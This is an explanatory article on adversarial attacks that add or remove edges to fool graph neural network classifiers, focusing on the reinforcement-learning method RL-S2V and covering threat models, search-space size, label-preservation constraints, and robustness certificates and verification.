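# Attacking graph classifiers by adding or removing edges, learned with reinforcement learning

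## Graph classifiers, attackers and the search for a few edges

A graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation database, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts a label for a whole graph or for one of its nodes. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary data can still give a wrong answer after someone adds or removes a few edges. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats the choice of those edges as a sequence of decisions. Its method, RL-S2V, trains a program to make these decisions by reinforcement learning, which means the program learns from rewards.

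The motivating case was credit scoring. If a model rates people partly by their contacts, a fraudster might improve a bad rating by befriending people with good ones. How practical such attacks are depends on the setting. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, notes that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite arbitrary edges, which a real adversary may not be able to do. The published experiments use benchmark data and serve mainly to measure how robust a classifier is.

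### Graphs and the models that classify them

A graph is written $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of its $N$ nodes and $E$ is the set of its edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. A second table, $X$, holds the node features, with one row of numbers per node. Cora, a citation network that appears in much of this research, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven classes. An edge flip either adds an edge between two nodes that lack one or removes an existing edge.

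Node classification assigns labels to single nodes, usually within one large graph. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a model on 20 labelled papers per class in Cora and tested it on 1,000 others. The test papers and their links were in the graph during training, but their labels were not. This setting is called transductive. In graph classification, each graph has its own label, and the model must label graphs that were not in the training data (the inductive setting). One example is classifying drug molecules by their function.

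A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. Kipf and Welling's version, the graph convolutional network (GCN), does so with the layer

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2} \tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors after $l$ layers and starts as the feature table $X$. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde D$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of edges, including the one to itself. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights adjusted in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node $v$, the layer takes a weighted sum over $v$ and its neighbours, in which neighbour $u$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde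 d_u \tilde d_v}$, so neighbours with more edges count for less.

A small example shows how flipping an edge changes this calculation. Suppose three nodes in a row, a–b–c, have one feature each, with values 0, 0 and 3, and the weight $W$ is 1. With self-connections, their degrees are 2, 3 and 2. After one layer, node a has the value 0, because both a and its only neighbour started at 0. Node b has $3/\sqrt{6} \approx 1.22$, and node c has $3/2 = 1.5$. Adding the edge a–c makes all three degrees 3 and all three values 1. Node a's value changes because it gains c as a neighbour. Node b's value changes too, even though b is not on the new edge, because c's higher degree reduces its weight in b's sum.

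A second layer repeats the step on the new values, so each node also receives information from nodes two edges away. A node's receptive field is the part of the graph that can influence the prediction for that node. In Kipf and Welling's two-layer model, the last layer gives one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

To label a whole graph, the model needs one more step, called pooling or readout, which merges all node vectors into one vector used for the prediction. The merged vector is commonly the sum, mean or maximum of the node vectors, according to *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023). In the three-node example, the added edge moves the sum from 2.72 to 3, the mean from 0.91 to 1 and the maximum from 1.5 to 1. A classifier that separates two classes with a threshold of 2.9 on the sum would change its answer. The choice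 of readout also limits which graphs the model can distinguish. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that a sum preserves the full collection of vectors, a mean preserves only their proportions, and a maximum ignores how often each one occurs. A model with a mean readout therefore cannot distinguish a graph from two separate copies of it.

### The attacker's problem

Call the trained model that the attacker tries to make err the target classifier, $f$, and let $y$ be the correct label of the graph $G$. The attacker has a budget $m$, the largest number of edge flips allowed, and looks for a changed graph $\tilde G$ that solves

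$$\max_{\tilde G} \; \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde G) \neq y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |E \,\triangle\, \tilde E| \le m \;\text{ and }\; y(\tilde G) = y.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $E \,\triangle\, \tilde E$ is the set of edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. In node classification, $f$ also takes the node under attack. The last condition, the equivalence constraint, requires the changed graph to have the same correct label as the original. Without it, an attacker could turn one molecule into another and count the classifier's correct new answer as a mistake. Enforcing the constraint is awkward when nobody knows the correct label of the changed graph.

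Papers differ in how they count the budget. Dai and colleagues write the limit as a strict inequality but describe $m$ as the maximum, which implies "at most $m$". *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) counts each pair of nodes once. The formula in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) counts changed entries in the whole adjacency matrix, where each undirected edge appears twice. Taken literally, a budget of 10 allows ten flips under the benchmark paper's rule but at most five under the survey's.

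Papers also differ in what they mean by "targeted". Dai and colleagues call their attack non-targeted because any wrong label counts as a success. Jin and colleagues list the same attack as targeted because, in node classification, they use the word for attacks on chosen nodes.

The objective gives a search little guidance, because a flip that brings the classifier close to a mistake scores 0, the same as a flip that does nothing. Many attacks therefore maximise the classifier's loss instead, or reduce its margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. Suppose the three class scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the first class correct, so the margin is 0.3. If a flip changes the scores to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the prediction is still right, but the margin has dropped to 0.05, so the attacker can tell that the flip helped.

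### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker can see

RL-S2V is an evasion attack, which changes the input of a trained classifier without changing the classifier. A poisoning attack changes the data before training. Jin and colleagues fit both into one formula, in which the model is trained on a graph $G'$ and evaluated on the attacked graph $\hat G$. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the clean graph and poisoning if $G'$ is $\hat G$. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, observe that poisoning arises naturally in node classification, where the test nodes belong to the training graph and changing them also changes what the model learns.

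Ngo and colleagues scored the same flips with and without retraining in a benchmark of more than 453,000 experiments. They first ran the trained model on each attacked graph, then retrained it on that graph. One of the attacks was Nettack, which uses a substitute model to choose its changes. The GCN had classified all the target nodes correctly before the attack. With a budget of one change on Cora, Nettack made it misclassify 29.6% of them without retraining and 33.5% with it. Retraining itself may account for some of the difference, since ten of the fifty targets in each run were nodes the model had only narrowly got right. The figure without retraining is an attack success rate in the usual sense, meaning the share of attacked instances whose predicted label changes within the budget.

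Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs to know. Dai and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, listed in the table from most to least. A query is one run of the target classifier on a graph the attacker supplies. The last column gives the nearest term in the 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute.

| Setting | What the attacker can use | Nearest general term |
|---|---|---|
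| White-box attack (WBA) | Everything, including parameters and gradients | White-box |
| Practical black-box attack with confidence (PBA-C) | Predicted labels and confidence scores | Score-based black-box |
| Practical black-box attack, discrete (PBA-D) | Predicted labels only | Decision-based black-box |
| Restricted black-box attack (RBA) | Queries on some instances, but none on the instances attacked | Transfer attack, loosely |

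White-box access is a strong assumption, but according to NIST, testing under it shows how a system holds up against the worst case. The restricted setting, in the bottom row, differs from an ordinary transfer attack, where the attacker works out the changes on a substitute model and then applies them to the real one. In the restricted setting, the model stays the same and the graphs change. The attacker may practise on one set of graphs and must then alter others without running the classifier on them. This excludes any search that starts afresh on each graph and needs feedback from the classifier, but a learned rule for choosing edges can still work if it carries over to new graphs.

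Much other work falls outside these four levels. Ngo and colleagues use a "gray-box" setting, in which the attacker has the training data and labels and uses them to train a substitute model. Xu and colleagues instead use "gray-box" to describe an attacker who needs full access to the target while training a generator of adversarial examples, but no access afterwards.

### Counting the possible flips

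Cora's 2,708 nodes form $2{,}708 \times 2{,}707 / 2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ pairs, and an attacker could flip any of them. Only 5,429 of these flips remove an edge; the rest add one. An attacker allowed two flips has about 6.7 trillion combinations to choose from, and one allowed three has about 8 quintillion. At a thousand queries a second, testing every single flip would take about an hour, and testing every pair of flips would take more than 200 years. By comparison, NIST reports that recent black-box attacks, across machine learning generally, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

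Restricting the attacker makes these numbers much smaller. If the attacker may flip only edges at the target node, Cora has 2,707 possible single flips, 3.66 million pairs of flips and 3.3 billion triples. Whole-graph classification often involves much smaller graphs. A graph with 50 nodes has 1,225 possible single flips, 749,700 pairs and about 306 million triples. Exhaustive search is therefore feasible for one flip and sometimes for two, but it soon becomes infeasible as the number of flips grows.

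Attacking a graph is also hard because an edge is either present or absent, whereas an attacker can change a pixel in an image by a tiny amount and follow the classifier's gradient. Xu and colleagues warn that gradient methods built for images may fail on graphs for this reason. The effect of adding or removing one edge can also depend on other changes. Suppose a two-layer GCN classifies node a, and nodes c and d lie in a distant part of the graph. Adding the edge c–d alone doesn't change the prediction for a. If the attacker also adds a–c, then d is two steps from a and its features enter the calculation. Ranking changes by their individual effects can therefore put a useful one at the bottom.

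### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is designed for choices whose value depends on later choices. In the standard terms, given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by its states, actions, transitions and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and the agent seeks a policy with the highest expected total reward. In an edge attack, the agent is the attacking program, the state is roughly the partly changed graph, and the action is the next edge flip.

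The Q-function $Q^*(s, a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When an action has only one possible outcome, it satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^*(s, a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Murphy's example is a corridor of three squares, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, with a goal below the third that pays a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the step down from $s_3$ is worth 1, and the step before it is worth

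$$Q^*(s_2, \text{down}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

By the same rule, the step down from $s_1$ has a value of 0.81. An agent that knows $Q^*$ doesn't need to plan any further, because it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

Reinforcement-learning texts call that action "greedy", which can be confused with a greedy edit method, an attack that repeatedly makes the single flip that looks best now without planning ahead. The Q-function already includes future rewards, so it is short-sighted in the same way only if $\gamma = 0$. In that case, the first two steps down in the corridor are worth nothing.

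Q-learning estimates the Q-function from experience. After each step the agent moves its current estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s, a) = (1 - \eta)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s, a) + \eta \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', a') \right),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. If every estimate in the corridor starts at 0 and $\eta = 1$, the first run to the goal teaches the agent only that the last step is worth 1. The second run gives the step before it the value 0.9, and the third gives the first step 0.81. A reward that comes only at the end takes several runs to inform the early choices. The agent must also try actions that do not look best, and a common scheme, called $\epsilon$-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the best-looking one otherwise.

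With a table of estimates, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps visiting every pair of state and action and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Such a table would be too large for Cora, where one flip can produce 3.67 million graphs, each with 3.67 million possible next flips, so the second flip alone would need about 13 trillion entries. A neural network replaces the table in problems of this size. It computes $Q(s, a)$ from a description of the state and action, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, usually on past steps drawn at random from a store called a replay buffer. The network can then estimate values for states that did not appear in training. Convergence is no longer guaranteed, because the network learns from targets that it partly computes itself, and Murphy describes simple problems in which such estimates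 grow without limit.

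## What changing edges can and cannot do

An edge flip affects a prediction only through the classifier's calculation, so the form of that calculation limits every attacker, however it chooses its flips.

### How a flip reaches a prediction

Suppose an attacker flips the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, and the target classifier is a GNN that sums over neighbours. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) traces the effect layer by layer. The input features don't depend on the edges, so nothing changes at layer 0. At layer 1 only $u$ and $v$ get new values, because only their lists of neighbours have changed. At layer 2 their neighbours change too, and by layer $\ell$ the change can reach any node within $\ell - 1$ steps of $u$ or $v$. A node's prediction comes from the last layer, $L$, so the flip can affect it only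 if $u$ or $v$ lies within $L - 1$ steps of that node. In a two-layer model, one end of the flipped edge must therefore be the target node or one of its neighbours to affect the target's prediction.

Degree normalisation carries the effect of a flip one step further. In a GCN, a flip at $u$ changes $u$'s weight in its neighbours' sums, as with node c in the three-node example, so those neighbours already change at layer 1. A two-layer GCN can therefore respond to a flip whose nearer end is two steps from the target. The response may be weak. For example, if the degree of $u$ rises from 4 to 5, its weight in each neighbour's sum falls by about 11%. Mean aggregation lacks this extra reach because it divides only by the degree of the node taking the average.

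A flip outside the receptive field has no effect on the prediction. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, call such flips a waste of budget and leave them out of their search. If 30 of Cora's 2,708 nodes lie within range of the target, for example, only 80,775 of its 3.67 million possible flips, or about 2%, touch one of them. The receptive field can change during an attack, however, because an added edge may bring distant nodes into range. The search can't be narrowed this way for whole-graph classifiers, because the readout merges the vectors of all nodes and a flip anywhere can alter the result.

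### Adding and deleting under mean aggregation

A small example shows how much depends on the neighbours a node already has. Suppose a classifier gives every node a score based on its features, averages the target's score with those of its neighbours, and predicts class A if the average is positive and class B if it is negative. The target and its three neighbours all score +1. After the attacker deletes $j$ of these neighbours and adds $k$ new ones that score −1, the average is

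$$\frac{4 - j - k}{4 - j + k}.$$

With deletions alone ($k = 0$), the average stays at 1, even when the target has lost all its neighbours. With additions alone, it falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.33, 0.14, 0 and then −0.11, so the fifth added neighbour changes the prediction. Combining deletions and additions still takes five flips, because each flip lowers the numerator by one. At least two of the five must be additions, because there are only three edges to delete.

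A target with one neighbour is easier to attack. If the target and its neighbour both score +1, the average falls to 0.33, 0 and −0.2 as the attacker adds one, two and three neighbours that score −1. In general, if all $d$ neighbours have the same +1 score as the target, the attacker needs $d + 2$ flips to make the average negative in this model.

Deleting edges can be enough to flip the sign of the average score when the neighbours disagree. If the target and two of its neighbours score +1 and its other two neighbours score −1, the average of all five is 0.2. Deleting the edge to one agreeing neighbour brings the average to 0, and deleting the edges to both brings it to −0.33.

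Additions have another advantage, which doesn't show when every score is ±1. An addition can connect the target to any node in the graph, whereas a deletion can only remove an existing neighbour's contribution. If a distant node scored −5, one edge to it would lower the first target's average from 1 to −0.2.

Lu and colleagues tested attacks on trained networks that only delete edges. They used four-layer GNNs with sum aggregation on Cora, treated citations as directed edges, and computed how many deletions each node's prediction withstands. One deletion was enough to change the prediction for 580 of the 2,708 nodes, and another 664 needed between two and eight. For 1,447 nodes, more than half, the search found no set of deletions that changed the prediction. For the remaining 17, it reached the ten-minute time limit.

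### What edges cannot supply

An edge attacker chooses which nodes' features enter a node's calculation but cannot change the features themselves. The target's own features also stay in the sum, and if the target has no neighbours left, the classifier uses only those features. A model that ignores edges is immune to the attack, the usual example being a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node by its features alone. However, an MLP loses accuracy wherever the edges carry useful information. Yet Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that adding or removing a few edges can push a GNN's accuracy below that of an MLP.

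Dai and colleagues justify their focus on edges partly by claiming that a series of edge changes can also add or delete nodes, but this is only half true. An attacker can isolate a node by deleting all its edges, after which it sends nothing to its former neighbours. This takes one change per edge, so isolating a well-connected node may exceed the budget. The isolated node also remains in the graph, and a whole-graph classifier still includes its vector in the readout. If the task is to count a graph's separate pieces, the isolated node counts as a new piece, which a deleted node would not.

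Flipping edges cannot add a node, because it only changes entries in an adjacency matrix of fixed size. The attacker can connect an isolated node that already exists, but cannot create one with features of its choosing. In the averaging example, if every existing node scored +1, no set of flips could work, but an attacker who could create a node scoring −5 would need only one new edge.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), Wan, Kenlay and colleagues treat node injection as a separate kind of attack. In one experiment, they attacked a GCN that detects fake news from Twitter discussions, with accounts as nodes and replies or retweets as edges. They considered it impractical for an attacker to alter the links between existing accounts, so their attacker created new accounts, up to 5% of the number already in the discussion, and gave them the features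 of new users. Each new account could have at most as many links as an average existing account. The attack reduced the detector's effectiveness by a third.

### Keeping the correct label

Dai and colleagues give two ways to enforce the equivalence constraint, which keeps the correct label unchanged. If a classifier $f^*$ that is always right is available, they use it directly:

$$\mathcal{I}(G, \tilde G, c) = \mathbb{1}\left[f^*(G, c) = f^*(\tilde G, c)\right].$$

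Here $c$ is the node under attack, which drops out when the label belongs to the whole graph. An attack is valid only if $\mathcal{I} = 1$. When no such classifier exists, they require the change to be small and local:

$$\mathcal{I}(G, \tilde G, c) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,|E \,\triangle\, \tilde E| \le m\,\right] \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\tilde E \subseteq \mathcal{N}(G, b)\right].$$

The set $\mathcal{N}(G, b)$ contains all pairs of nodes at most $b$ steps apart in the original graph. Existing edges join nodes one step apart, so the second factor restricts only additions. With $b = 2$, a new edge in a friendship network must join two people who already share a friend. The idea is that a person who suddenly gains many friends, or befriends someone with whom they share no friends, would look suspicious.

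Counting connected components has a known $f^*$. A component is a set of nodes that are all reachable from one another and from no other node, and a program can count components exactly by walking through the graph once. A graph with the path a–b–c and a separate edge d–e has two components. Adding c–d joins them, leaving one. Deleting a–b instead cuts off node a, making three. Adding a–c to the original graph closes a triangle and leaves the count at two. A classifier that changes its answer after either of the first two edits may be right, but changing it after the third is an error.

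The constraint can exclude most of the search space in this task. A graph of 45 nodes in three equal components has 990 possible single flips, and 675 of them are invalid because they would join two components. Deleting an edge is also invalid if that edge is the only path between its two endpoints.

The small-change rule gives weaker protection. It prevents an attacker from joining two components, since no path connects their nodes, but it allows the attacker to delete a–b, and that one flip changes the correct answer. Dai and colleagues recognised this danger in their experiments on citation networks, where they let the attacker delete only one edge, within two hops of the target. They warned that deleting two or more might violate the constraint because papers in these networks have so few links.

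### When flips change the right answer

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often small edge changes alter the correct label in node classification. Real datasets don't provide correct labels for changed graphs, so they generated artificial graphs from known probabilities. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. The chance of an edge was 0.63% between two nodes of the same class and 0.15% between two nodes of different classes, which gives the same average number of edges of each kind as in Cora. The node features came from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, with centres $K$ standard deviations apart. From the known probabilities, they could calculate any node's most likely class given its features and edges. They used this calculation, called the Bayes optimal classifier, as the reference for the correct label.

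They then added a new node to the graph, connected it to several nodes of the other class, and checked whether the new node's most likely class had changed. The table gives the results as percentages. The upper two rows show the optimal classifier's accuracy with and without the edges.

| | $K=0.1$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 50.8 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
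| Best accuracy from features and edges | 89.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Correct label changes after 1 added edge | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| After 2 added edges | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| After 3 added edges | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| After (node's degree + 2) added edges | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

When the edges matter most, at $K = 1$, adding three edges changes the correct label for almost half the nodes. The last row corresponds to the $d + 2$ flips needed to change the prediction of the averaging classifier above when all neighbours agreed. With a budget that large, an attack that changes the prediction has usually changed the correct label as well.

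Gosch and colleagues therefore redefine a successful attack. Let $f$ be the target classifier and $g$ the reference, and suppose they make the same prediction on the original graph. The changed graph is adversarial only if $f$'s prediction changes and $g$'s does not. They call the opposite error, where $g$'s prediction changes and $f$'s does not, over-robustness. An ordinary robustness test counts this error as a success because it counts every unchanged prediction as one, so a classifier that always predicts the same class would score perfectly.

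Every GNN tested was over-robust to some degree. At $K = 0.5$, with as many edge changes allowed as the node had edges, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a weak attack lay beyond the point where the correct label changed. This attack connected the node to those nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. On the real citation network Cora-ML, half of a GCN's predictions for papers with a single link survived more than ten changes by the weak attack, but without a reference classifier nobody can say how many of these predictions should have changed.

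It is uncertain how far these percentages carry over to real data. In the artificial graphs, the "correct" label is the most probable one given the features and edges, whereas a paper's subject is a fact about its text, and a false entry in a citation database doesn't change it. On that view, even ten flips leave the correct label in place, though they may remove the evidence a classifier would need to find it. This objection has less force for labels that depend on the graph itself, such as the number of components. Label changes also seem to matter less when comparing models, since with strong attacks Gosch and colleagues found the same robustness ranking whether or not they took those changes into account.

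### Proving that no attack exists

If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A robustness certificate rules this out by proving that no allowed set of flips changes a given prediction. The averaging example has a simple certificate. The scores of the target and its three neighbours add up to 4, and if every node in the graph scores between −1 and +1, each flip lowers the total by at most 1. After any three flips the total is still at least 1, so the prediction doesn't change.

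Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, produced the first certificates for GNNs against changes to the graph structure. They cover models based on personalised PageRank, a way to measure how close nodes are to a given node. Imagine a walker who starts at the target $t$. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The weight $\pi_t(v)$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $v$. The model first computes a score $H_{v,c}$ for each node $v$ and class $c$ from the node's features alone, then averages the scores with these weights. The margin between the correct class $y$ and another class $c$ is

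$$m_{y,c}(t) = \sum_v \pi_t(v)\,(H_{v,y} - H_{v,c}).$$

Edges affect only the weights $\pi_t(v)$. The attacker may include or leave out each edge in a "fragile" set, and wants to make the margin negative. If the smallest margin it can reach is positive for every other class, the prediction is certified.

To find that minimum, Bojchevski and Günnemann treat the walk as an MDP. The states are nodes, unlike in RL-S2V, where they are partly changed graphs. The action at a node is a choice of which fragile edges to flip there, and the walker collects the reward $r_v = H_{v,c} - H_{v,y}$ at each visit to $v$. More reward for the walker means a smaller margin, so the best policy gives the worst-case graph. They find it by policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. For the current graph, the algorithm solves

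$$x_i = r_i + \alpha \cdot (\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } i \text{ links to}),$$

where $x_i$ is the total reward the walker can expect from node $i$ onwards before jumping back. It then compares each possible neighbour $j$ with the current average. Linking to $j$ helps the attacker if $x_j$ is above the average, and removing a link helps if $x_j$ is below it. Suppose node $i$ links to two nodes with values 0.2 and −0.6, so the average is −0.2. Removing the link to the second gives an improvement score of 0.4, and adding a link to a node with value 0.5 gives 0.7. With one flip allowed at $i$, the algorithm adds the link. It makes such choices at every node, recalculates $x$ and stops when the choices no longer change.

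The method finds the exact worst case in polynomial time if each node has its own budget, known as a local budget, and there is no limit on the total, because the flips chosen at one node then don't limit those at another. The worst flips for a given pair of classes are also the same for every target, so in a dataset with seven classes at most 49 runs cover all nodes. With 10,000 fragile edges, a run took a few seconds. Since the result is exact, whenever the margin is negative the method also produces a graph that changes the prediction.

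A single budget for the whole graph, such as the $m$ used in RL-S2V, makes the problem W[1]-hard, because each flip used at one node leaves fewer for the others. Computer scientists therefore expect any exact algorithm's running time to grow more steeply with graph size as the budget increases. Bojchevski and Günnemann handle this case by solving a relaxed problem that gives a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound still proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) adapts the policy iteration to flips with different costs.

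Their tests on citation networks agree with the averaging example in two ways. More nodes were certifiably robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. Nodes surrounded by others of their own class also had larger worst-case margins.

These certificates require the margin to be a simple weighted sum, which it isn't in a GNN that applies a non-linear function between layers. Lu and colleagues show that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete for such networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, translate the network and the allowed flips into constraints and use a general-purpose solver to search for a graph that satisfies them all and changes the prediction. If the solver proves there is none, the node is robust. Their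 tool, GNNev, was the first exact verifier to cover mean and maximum aggregation as well as sums.

Lu and colleagues replaced the general solver with a simpler search called RobLight. It marks every edge that the attacker could flip as unknown and computes the lowest and highest value each node could take at each layer. If these ranges prove that the correct class wins, the search ends. Otherwise it picks one unknown edge and repeats the process with that edge present and with it absent. On Cora, with four-layer sum networks and budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, RobLight settled 10,826 of 10,832 cases within five minutes each, and GNNev settled 8,122. The node-level tests allowed only deletions. The tests that allowed additions used molecule and protein graphs, which averaged 18 and 33 nodes and have far fewer possible edges than Cora.

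Certificates against poisoning need a different approach, because a flip may alter the trained model itself. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, divide the edges into $k$ groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. Each flip affects only one group and so at most one vote. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the outcome withstands

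$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips, apart from a small correction for ties. A result of 500 votes to 200 would be safe against 150 flips.

Citation graphs have few edges to divide. With more than 50 groups on Cora-ML, the nodes in each group had almost no edges left, and the combined model did worse than an MLP, which no edge flip can affect. Gosch and colleagues solved this by training a first model on each group and adding artificial edges between nodes it confidently placed in the same class. That restored accuracy on unattacked data to about 76% and gave certificates that beat the MLP. This method works only where linked nodes tend to share a class.

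A certificate also doesn't show whether the correct label stays the same under the flips it covers. At $K = 1$ in the artificial graphs, a classifier with a guarantee against $d + 2$ flips would have to be wrong on some changed graph for nearly every node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues designed an attack that chooses flips to reduce the share of nodes for which a certificate holds.

### Where successful flips fall

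Wan and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for edge flips that fool whole-graph classifiers, then examined the changed graphs. The successful flips tended to cluster, often sharing an endpoint or lying a short distance apart, even though a flip anywhere in the graph can affect such a classifier.

Many flips also altered the graph's communities, which are groups of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the outside. On IMDB-M, a dataset of film collaborations, attacks on a GCN tended to merge communities or delete edges within them. Attacks on a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums over neighbours without the GCN's degree normalisation, instead added edges within communities and deleted edges between them. An attacker who learns which edges to change when attacking one model may therefore need a different rule for another.

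Some models were also vulnerable at nodes with few links. In the Twitter experiment, the attack almost never linked the injected accounts to the original tweet, but to accounts on the periphery of the discussion. In a GCN, a neighbour with few links has a larger weight, which may explain part of this pattern. All these observations come from examples produced by one search method, so they reflect the tendencies of that method as well as of the models.

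In a separate experiment on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, Wan and colleagues attacked a GCN first without restrictions and then with the rule that a new edge must join nodes at most two steps apart, as in Dai and colleagues' constraint with $b = 2$. The rule did not lower the success rate, perhaps because, given the clustering, most useful additions already satisfied it. The success rate dropped slightly when the attacker also had to rewire edges, which means removing an edge from a node and giving that node a new edge to another node as one action.

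The test allowed a generous budget of up to $0.03\,n^2$ edge flips for a graph of $n$ nodes, or 48 for a graph of 40. The search used fewer when it could, but the setup did not check whether the changed protein would still belong to its original class. A two-hop rule keeps each new edge local, but enough local edges can still produce a substantially different graph.

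## An edge attack as a sequence of decisions

An attacker who cannot test every set of edge flips can choose edges to flip one at a time and learn from past attempts which choices lead the classifier to make a mistake. Dai and colleagues describe this as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, one with a fixed number of steps. Their method, RL-S2V, was the first to attack graph data with reinforcement learning, according to Jin and colleagues.

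### The parts of the process

The state at step $t$ is the pair $s_t = (\hat G_t, c)$, where $\hat G_t$ is the graph as changed so far and $c$ is the target node. The attack starts from the original graph $G$, so $s_1 = (G, c)$. Whole-graph classification has no target node, so the state is just the graph. In node classification, the state must include the target because every attack on a network such as Cora starts from the same graph.

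An action $a_t = (u, v)$ adds an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, or removes the edge if there already is one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes, so RL-S2V picks the two nodes one after the other. The transition is deterministic, since the next state is the same graph with that one edge added or removed. The attacker can compute the next state itself and needs the classifier only for the reward.

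That reward comes after the last flip. If the final graph is $\tilde G$, it is

$$r(\tilde G, c) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(\tilde G, c) \neq y, \\ -1 & \text{if } f(\tilde G, c) = y, \end{cases}$$

and every earlier reward is 0. A policy that succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so an average reward of 0.2 means a success rate of 60%. When the attacker can see confidence scores, Dai and colleagues also allow the classifier's loss on the final graph as the reward. They set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so the final reward counts in full at every step.

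The process ends after exactly $m$ flips, although the budget is only an upper limit. A forced extra flip could spoil a successful attack, so Dai and colleagues let the attacker use spare steps on dummy edges, which leave the real graph unchanged. Without dummy edges, the attacker could use up spare steps only in pairs, by flipping an edge and flipping it back, so with $m = 3$ it could finish with one or three changes but not two.

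Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, give a reason for ignoring how the attacker reached the current state: each partly changed graph can count as a new graph to attack. The new graph comes with a smaller budget, however, and the best flip may depend on how many flips remain. Dai and colleagues therefore start from a separate Q-function for each step. Leaving aside the split into two node choices, these are

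$$Q^*_m(s_m, a_m) = r(\tilde G, c), \qquad Q^*_t(s_t, a_t) = \max_{a} Q^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1}, a) \quad \text{for } t < m.$$

With the ±1 reward, the exact Q-value of a flip is +1 if some choice of the remaining flips still leads to a wrong prediction, and −1 if none does. These values can be uninformative. If one particular flip is enough to cause a wrong prediction and the budget is three, every first flip has the value +1, because the attacker can undo it with the second flip and use the third to make the flip that works. If no attack exists within the budget, every flip has the value −1.

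### The order of the flips

Removing one edge and then adding another gives the same graph as adding first and removing second. An attacker can therefore make $m$ different flips in $m!$ orders, all with the same result. That is 2 orders for two flips, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten.

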